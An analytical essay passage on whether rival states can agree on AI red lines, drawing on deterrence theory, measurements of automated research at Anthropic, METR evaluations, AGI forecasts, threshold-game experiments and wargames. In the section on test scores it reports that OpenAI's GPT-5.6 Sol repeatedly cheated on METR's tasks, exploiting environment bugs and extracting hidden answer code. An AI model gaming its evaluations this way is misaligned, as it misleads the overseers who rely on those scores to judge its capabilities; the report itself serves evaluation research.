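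Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, are more hopeful about transparency. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If B can see A's decision to invest, the threat of a preventive war deters A from investing, and peace holds. If A might invest undetected, it is tempted to complete the shift before B can stop it, and B may strike without conclusive evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a plain-language account of the argument from Political Violence at a Glance, gives Iran as an example. Iran says that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but it would say the same if it wanted to shift the balance of power.

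AI development is also an investment, so this argument favours disclosure. But the deterrent works only if B can recognize an attempt to shift the balance. B could see every chip and training run in A's AI programme and still disagree with A about whether they amounted to such an attempt, especially since companies build the same systems for commercial reasons.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. Unless the two reach a nonproliferation deal, the watcher waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long and the rival gets the weapon first, and it may also attack by mistake. These errors arise even though both states know what a nuclear weapon is. With AI, the watcher can make the same errors and also misjudge which capability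 to wait for.

How long the watcher can afford to wait depends on how fast it can react. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, argue that threats of sabotage keep the peace only if states can detect and respond to dangerous development faster than a rival can secretly advance beyond the permitted level. In terms of the illustration, let F be the capability that B fears, v the speed of A's progress and t the time B needs to detect it and respond. B must then act at

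R = F − vt.

If F is 80, A gains 5 points a month and B needs six months, B's danger point is 50. If automated research doubled A's speed, the danger point would fall to 20, and a programme at 30 would be past it without having advanced. Two governments could agree that 80 was the dangerous level and still disagree about when B would attack, because their estimates of v or t differed.

The formula also suggests that A can reassure B without agreeing on a common threshold. If inspections cut B's reaction time from six months to two, B's danger point moves from 50 to 70, and B can safely wait longer. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins if automated research proves too late a trigger. But more information does not always reassure. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*,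 a Chicago Policy Review summary of Bas and Coe's work, reports that better intelligence and sabotage can have counterintuitive effects, and that a policy meant to discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage others.

### Smooth progress and the search for a stopping place

Even if B knows what outcome it fears, it may struggle to say which step toward that outcome is unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. They see no obvious place for China to draw a line if the United States advances gradually toward superintelligence. MIRI expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to increase smoothly, so a rival could never easily justify claiming that a particular advance had crossed the line.

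Suppose that B loses 2 for every point A gains beyond 50, and still loses 20 if it sabotages A. If B considers each step by itself, it will never sabotage A, because no single step loses it more than 2, but after 25 steps it will have lost 50. B can avoid this by treating the first step as a sign of the rest. Finland did something like this in 1939, when it refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. The result was a war that Fearon thinks both sides clearly wished to avoid.

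B has difficulty convincing A that it will fight over a step that hardly matters in itself. A is more likely to believe this if the step stands out from those around it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), used the idea of a focal point, a solution on which people converge because each expects the others to notice it. A river can limit a war in this way, as can the difference between using no nuclear weapons and using a few. In AI research, removing the last human from the process would stand out more than raising the automated share of the work from 60 to 61 per cent.

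"AGI" is a focal point only in a limited sense. It is probably the most conspicuous term in the debate, and two governments could easily settle on it but place it 30 points apart on the scale. Their shared use of the word would hide the disagreement until one of them acted on its own reading. The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states gain ground by exploiting gaps in one another's red lines. A threshold that each side reads differently leaves such a gap, and A may move into it without realizing that B considers the line crossed.

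Slow, smooth AI progress might leave B without a natural line to defend but also give it less reason to start a war. In work on territorial disputes, Fearon finds that this kind of commitment problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer of territory causes a sudden, large change in the chance of victory. If the states can keep adjusting the balance in small amounts, they can keep bargaining. Smooth progress that is also very fast would be worse, since B would have neither a natural line to defend nor much time to bargain.

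### Whether ambiguity that deters can also reassure

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by pointing to American warnings about cyberattacks and to legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain behaviour although lawmakers leave them undefined. They propose starting with ambiguous lines and letting continuing talks clarify how each state would respond to specific developments. If talks fail, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

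In the illustration, ambiguity strengthens B's threat because A, if it fears sabotage enough, will stop at 25, the lowest danger point it thinks possible. If B's real danger point is 60, B gains 35 points of restraint it never intended to enforce. But with an error of 10, A could be certain of reassuring B only by reporting a position of 19 or less. A could not prove that a programme already at 30 was harmless, even though B did not intend to attack it.

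The examples from law and deterrence differ from AI in important ways. Courts interpret a word like "reasonable" case by case, and people can learn from the rulings. Two rival states have no court, and one may learn what the other meant only when the sabotage begins. MIRI mentions Taiwan, where the United States practises "strategic ambiguity" but has an implicit red line at the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. The ambiguity there is mostly about how the United States would respond, and both governments would recognize the invasion. A state can still show that it hasn't crossed the line when only the response is ambiguous, but not when the trigger is.

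Talks could remove much of the problem without producing an exact threshold. Suppose they convinced A that B's danger point lay between 50 and 70. A's report of 30 would then be sure to reassure B, and A could advance to 44 before the risk returned. This part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is stronger than their defence of ambiguity, but the talks would have to overcome B's incentive to name a point nearer 25. Fearon allows that states may build a reputation for honesty if they face sufficiently similar situations often enough. Unlike a single announcement about AGI, regular talks about particular training methods or projects might provide such situations.

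Sabotage has different weaknesses as a message. A would have reason to take it seriously because it requires a sacrifice from B. But it comes only after A has crossed B's danger point, and A must be able to tell who did it and why. Anonymous sabotage may still make A fear for its project, but A can learn little from an unexplained malfunction about where B's danger point lies.

Pressure can nevertheless make reassurance more believable. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a formal model published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, considers a declining state that does not know whether a rising one shares its interests. If the declining state practises limited containment short of war, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, good enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. By the same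 reasoning, modest measures such as export controls might make Chinese or American restraint in AI more convincing. The state imposing them could more easily judge whether the other state meant well, but the other state would still have to find out which activities it was expected to avoid.

If B threatens to attack A for passing 60, it also implicitly promises not to attack below 60. Credible means of sabotage strengthen the threat, but they also make A more worried that B will attack early. A clear trigger strengthens both the threat and the promise, provided that B keeps to it when A's programme speeds up or B's own falls behind.

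## How far measurements and forecasts disagree about the distance to AGI

In the illustration, states A and B could both place A's programme on one scale from 0 to 100. AI has no such scale, and companies, outside testers and forecasters measure progress in many different ways. In 2026 the same systems could look close to a feared threshold on one measure and far from it on another.

### Automated research at Anthropic

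Hendrycks and Khoja favour automated AI research as the danger point, and the AI company Anthropic has published figures on it. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its own model, Claude, performs. The index rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

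Claude led less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February and 26 per cent by August. At that point, over 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5.

A fearful rival would concentrate on the trend. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led had doubled nearly five times in six months, and at that pace two more doublings would bring it to 100% in less than three months. The rival would also notice that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Anthropic already had as many agents as Hendrycks's example of a red line, which was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

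A calm rival would point out that the automation was not complete. If the share Claude led kept rising by about four percentage points a month instead of doubling, it would take another year and a half to reach 100 per cent, and humans would still be supervising. The rival could also cite the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. It reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress due to AI.

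The index and the system card are compatible because the first concerns the share of work that AI does and the second concerns speed. Suppose that AI takes over a share s of researchers' working time and does that part k times as fast, while people do the rest at the old pace. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If s is 26 per cent and k is 10, the factor is 1.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the factor would be 1.35, because the other 74 per cent of the work would still take people as long as before. If AI instead doubled the speed of 90 per cent of the work, the factor would be 1.8. The work Claude collaborates on could therefore affect the pace of progress more than the work it leads.

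Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to measure how much of its own AI R&D work Claude leads. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed catalogue of AI research tasks that would give companies a common vocabulary for reporting where AI helps. Without a common vocabulary, another laboratory could describe the same work differently and arrive at a different percentage.

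In May 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

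### An outside measurement

Anthropic then gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

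The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

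These numbers fall on both sides of the line Anthropic used in September, which was a sustained doubling due to AI. The total is close to a doubling, but the part due to AI is somewhat below one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. In a comment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR reads her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. When METR published the report, Anthropic had not yet given its own judgment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised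 a company report on where it stood against the policy.

Much of the difference between a calm and an alarmed reading comes from whether unreleased models are counted. METR's data included several that Anthropic had finished training since July. thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR reached a higher figure because it added the newer internal models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A foreign government that followed only product launches would therefore have underestimated the company's progress.

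METR's figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on more open-ended work, such as choosing research directions. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But further automation could push the rate higher. Staff estimates were far larger. In informal polls, employees with the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

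Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A government trying to reassure a rival would face a more serious version of this problem, because the evidence that best shows how close a programme is to automated research may also help the rival get there.

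The acceleration could affect a rival's calculations even if nobody ever fully automated research. As the earlier example of reaction times showed, a rival has to act sooner when the other side's progress speeds up. One company's benchmark progress has roughly doubled in speed with humans still in charge of its research. That gives a government reason to worry already if it fears the speed, but not if it fears only the removal of humans.

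### Where companies draw the line

Three leading American AI companies have each set a threshold for automated research at which they promise stronger precautions. They define these thresholds differently, even though they sound like the same event, and did not design them for diplomacy.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, sets the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider that level reached if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if a generation of model improvement took one-fifth as long as similar progress did in 2024 and that pace held for several months. The second test requires a fivefold acceleration, whereas Anthropic looked for a twofold one in September. A company that had sped up twofold might have reached Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from OpenAI's.

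The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, though the framework gives no figure. It crosses the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. DeepMind can confirm the first only after the pace of research has increased. A model could cross the second while DeepMind still employed people to do the work, because that threshold depends on what the model could do.

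All three companies could therefore report honestly that they had not crossed their thresholds, but a rival could not compare the reports without knowing how much acceleration each company required, which years each used as a baseline, and whether each counted progress from other causes.

### Scores that depend on how the test is run

OpenAI's Critical threshold came up in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Testers give a model a range of software tasks, estimate how long each takes a skilled human, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however quickly the model works. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses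 that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run without stopping.

Sol kept cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more of this from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

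| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, while 11.3 hours is less than one and a half working days. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

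No scoring rule would suit every rival. A state that feared automated research would want to know whether Sol could solve long problems properly, so it would tend to count cheating as failure. One more worried about cyberattack might see unauthorized access to hidden files as a demonstration of the skill it feared. Both could accept METR's record of what Sol did and still disagree about how dangerous Sol was.

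METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a suspicious government would notice that it relied partly on the developer's data. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

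Scores can also differ widely without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, gives OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

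ARC Prize defends both scores. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and the nonprofit thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the test under those conditions. The second harness comes closer to showing what the model can do when its maker equips it well. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, took Astra's score from the second harness and Sol's from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra still led by a wide margin, 62.7 per cent to 7.8.

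For a rival worried about military or scientific use, the better-equipped system is probably more relevant, since a government is unlikely to deploy a model with restricted memory. But this makes it harder for a state to disclose how far it is from AGI. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that raised another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A state could truthfully disclose a model's modest score and then close much of the apparent distance by writing better software around the model, with no new training run for its rival to detect.

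### Whether AGI has arrived

At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and told reporters that people might one day trace its creation to "about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But he also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark that Siegler picks up in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials to have achieved AGI.

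OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites this definition alongside Astra's scores of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. These scores show that Astra is capable but still fails often. They do not settle whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, partly because office tests leave out much of the economy.

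ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On its test, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels when it ran in the more generous harness. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. The test's designers had wrongly expected efficiency to remain a dividing line between humans and AI.

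Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two of Marcus's own ten criteria (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, argues that critics have moved the threshold and that several of Marcus's criteria describe something closer to superintelligence. It also notes that he had earlier helped to write another definition, the one proposed in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories also include the MAIM co-author Eric Schmidt.

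Part of this disagreement is about evidence. Marcus had already objected to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI had arrived, arguing in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. Better tests could narrow that gap, but they would do less to settle disagreements over definitions. Toby Walsh, one of the experts consulted by Information Age, notes that AGI has no single test, and another, Rebecca Johnson, sees no stable definition for judging the claim.

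If a rival government had made "AGI" its red line, it would have had to decide in September 2026 whether an American company had crossed it. Brockman's words would have suggested that it had, while ARC Prize's would have suggested that it had not. The rival could also reasonably distrust what both the company and the company's government said, because a company gains customers and investors by announcing AGI, and a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to say that AGI was still far off.

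### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts of AGI combine a definition of the event with a belief about when it will happen. For three well-known sources, the table gives the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The figures from Metaculus, a forecasting website, are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

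| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test and two written tests, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test, does well at exams and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
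| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The range of dates, from 2028 to 2116, overstates how much forecasters disagree, partly because the dates refer to different events. Much the same community answers both Metaculus questions, and its two dates differ by four years mainly because the second event is harder to achieve. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a date only three years earlier than the experts' when both groups considered the same event. Both groups' dates are conditional on AGI being recognised before 2100. The expert panel saw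 an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree by then that AGI exists, so its median date of 2050 implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by that year.

The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues did not find a full explanation, but they noted that the question about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have led people to think harder about obstacles. A government that relied on the occupations question could honestly announce that AGI was generations away, while a rival that relied on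 the tasks question prepared for AGI to arrive within a working lifetime.

Differences of belief show up when separate groups answer the same question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports an earlier AI Impacts survey that allows a rough comparison between China and the United States. Researchers estimated in 2016 how long it would take to reach high-level machine intelligence. The median was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States. The respondents were not officials, many of the Chinese graduates may have worked abroad, and all of them answered long before today's systems existed, so the gap may be quite different now. But it runs in the opposite direction from the reports, discussed earlier, that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans about superintelligence.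 An American official would get a very different impression of Beijing's expectations from the Chinese-educated researchers than from those influential people.

Two governments can find out whether they disagree about what "AGI" means or about how AI will develop by forecasting the same concrete event, such as an AI system designing and training its successor without human help. If their dates converge, they mostly disagreed about the definition, and each can interpret the other's disclosures using its own definition. If one still expects the event in two years and the other in twenty, they disagree about how AI will develop, and a shared definition will not reassure the government that expects it sooner.

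## What experiments and wargames show about disputed or unknown thresholds

Two governments may both hold back enough to stay safe even if they don't know where AI becomes dangerous. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem in laboratory games, where members of a group must together give up enough money to avoid a loss for everyone. The experimenters vary what the players know about how much is enough. Most of the researchers had climate change in mind, but the games also resemble AI development when rival states share a danger, such as losing control of their systems, and each would rather leave the restraint to the other. The resemblance is weaker when one state fears domination by the other, because only one of them would suffer that loss.

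### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player €0.05, so on that basis alone a selfish player would have bought none. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made individual pledges, all of them non-binding.

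Of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight avoided the loss. The other two each failed because one player gave far less than promised. When players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When they knew the size of the loss but knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, every group suffered the loss. All ten groups also failed when both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

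Groups that knew the threshold and the loss contributed 151 chips on average. Those unsure only of the threshold contributed 77, although they had proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more. Almost everyone who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged, while 82 per cent of those unsure only of the threshold gave less. The groups that went on to fail would therefore have seemed the most reassuring to anyone judging by declarations.

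### How much uncertainty a group can bear

In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range within which the threshold might lie. The game was otherwise the same, with 100 students in each condition.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
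|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same games and not from a repeat. The sharp fall between the second and third rows is roughly what the paper's model predicts. Suppose that the group has contributed just enough to reach the top of the range, where it is safe. A player who withholds one €1 chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the €0.05 that the chip would have earned. If the range is W chips wide, withholding the chip also raises the chance of the €15 loss by 1/W. The player does better to contribute only if

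15/W ≥ 0.95, which means that W can be at most 15.8.

The last chip removes €1.50 of expected loss when the range is 10 chips, which makes it worth buying, but only €0.75 when the range is 20.

The widest range of uncertainty that still allows cooperation grows with the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150, the same formula would allow a range of 158 chips, and a group could in theory cooperate even under the widest range in the experiment. The results therefore do not show how precisely two governments would have to locate the danger point. A government that expects catastrophe can tolerate much more uncertainty about that point than one that expects a setback. If the two disagree about how bad the outcome would be, the less worried one may move closer to the danger point while the other still holds back.

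The players in these games knew that every value in the range was equally likely, but there are no agreed odds for the point at which AI becomes dangerous. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested how people play when they don't know the odds. They gave 180 students €40 each, in groups of six. Over ten rounds, the players decided how much to pay into a common account, and if the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was between €0 and €240, in steps of €20, with each value equally likely. The remaining groups had the same range, but another student had set the odds beforehand, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew them.

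All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with only two of the ten that knew the odds and none of those that knew neither. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups that knew the odds, because the best total for them was only €100. They averaged €101, which still left them more likely than not to suffer the loss. Groups that knew neither averaged €83, with totals ranging from €26 to €118.

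In the groups without odds, what members paid in the first round strongly predicted what they would pay later, but the targets they proposed did not. Afterwards, 40 per cent of these players said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of players who knew the threshold. When nobody knows where the threshold is, the first real sacrifice a rival makes to show restraint may be better evidence of what it will do than any target it announces, which fits Fearon's argument about cheap talk.

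Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, also tested what happens when better information arrives late. They ran a similar game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, but told some groups halfway through that the range had narrowed. Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold from the start reached $120, compared with three of the ten that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Four of the ten groups warned that it lay between $84 and $156 reached $120, as did seven of the ten warned that it lay between $108 and $132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the difference between three successes and seven could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning contributed the $132 that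 guaranteed safety. Most stopped partway through the range. A government might do the same if it learned that automated research became dangerous somewhere within the next two generations of models.

Uncertainty about a threshold does not always reduce restraint. In theory, it can increase contributions if the group has enough to gain, but the experiment in McBride's *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (2009) found only limited support for this. Hurlstone and colleagues cite a study in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated better than groups with no threshold. Vague warnings about AI could likewise lead both states to slow down, but not enough to be safe.

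### Different information about the same threshold

All the players in these groups knew equally little about the threshold, so the games test uncertainty about it, not disagreement. Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011) came closer to testing disagreement in *Crossing the Point of No Return*. They divided 384 students into groups of four and gave each player 10 points and a number from 3 to 8. The threshold was the sum of the four numbers, so a group would reach it exactly if every member contributed their own number. In some groups all four players received the same number and knew it, while in others each player received a separate number and saw only that one.

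When missing the threshold cost players half their earnings, groups with private numbers reached it less often than groups with a common number. Groups with private numbers could still have succeeded if players had followed their own numbers, but players did so in only 7 per cent of decisions, compared with 20 per cent when the number was common. Many gave an amount between what a low number and a high number required. Fischbacher and colleagues had expected this from people who care about fairness, because a player with a high number will guess that the others have lower ones and will not want to give more than they do. When missing the threshold cost only 9 per cent of earnings, contributions fell over time and private information did not affect how often groups reached the threshold.

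A government could behave like the player with the high number. If its analysts were unusually alarmed about automated research, it might assume that its rival's analysts were calmer, and hold back less than its own evidence warranted. But the players' numbers were all parts of one true threshold and nobody disputed anyone else's, whereas two governments can each believe that the other is wrong.

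It may help if each side can see that the other is investigating where the threshold lies. In *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025), letting players in a threshold game acquire private information about the threshold's location raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. Letting them also see whether their partner had acquired information raised it by another 11 points, mainly in pairs where both had done so.

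### Attacks out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which players, unlike those above, can attack one another. Two strangers each start with 1,500 yen and have a minute in which either may press a button. The first to press loses 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can't strike back. If neither presses, both keep everything, so a player has a financial reason to attack only if they expect to be attacked.

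*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes the experiment and repeats part of it. According to the paper, almost half the players attacked when both could. When only one player had a working button, one in 26 used it. Most of the attackers therefore seem to have acted from fear rather than spite. Nearly all of them pressed the button within the first second, which left no time to see what the other player would do.

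If both players are equally fast and the other player's chance of attacking is p, waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000p yen on average and attacking is worth 1,400 − 450p, so attacking pays once p exceeds about 18 per cent. In the 2017 experiment, researchers gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and cut the damage from an attack to 500 yen, which raised that figure to 33 per cent. Only 19 per cent of the students attacked. Whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group made no difference, but the groups were based only on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The 2017 experiment did not repeat the version with one working button, so the evidence that fear was the motive comes mainly from the small 2013 sample.

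The game has no danger point, and neither player grows stronger with time. The game is relevant because under MAIM each state can sabotage the other, and each may fear losing its own project first. A truthful report that A is far from AGI would not calm B's fear of sabotage. But the game probably exaggerates the temptation to strike first. Pressing the button disarms the opponent completely, while a state whose data centre has failed can still retaliate. Governments can also talk to each other before they act.

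### Wargames about an AI race

Wargames are much more realistic than experiments, but researchers have less control over them. The largest body of evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which teams play the United States, China and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, including students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. In 39 of the games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

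In each turn of the game, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to invest in AI research, and it may keep either decision secret. Research advances through levels that the designers fixed in advance, up to "radically transformative AI". The facilitators report that people hold a broad range of views about how AI will progress, but every team plays by the same sequence, so the designers have already settled much of what Washington and Beijing might dispute. None of the 12 recurring patterns the facilitators list concerns an argument over where the danger begins.

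Even with that question largely settled, the games often turned violent. The teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying radically transformative AI. In these cases the effective danger point was deployment, which comes much later than the automated research that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as the trigger. Teams found it hard to trust one another even after agreeing to slow down, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each government's autonomy. Such an agreement would address the loser's fear of domination, which remained despite a shared definition of the final level.

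These findings depend heavily on the three facilitators, who helped design the game, ruled on the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They wrote it partly from memory, because they had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Most participants came from circles already interested in AI risk, and may have been more inclined than real officials to see a rival's AI as a mortal threat.

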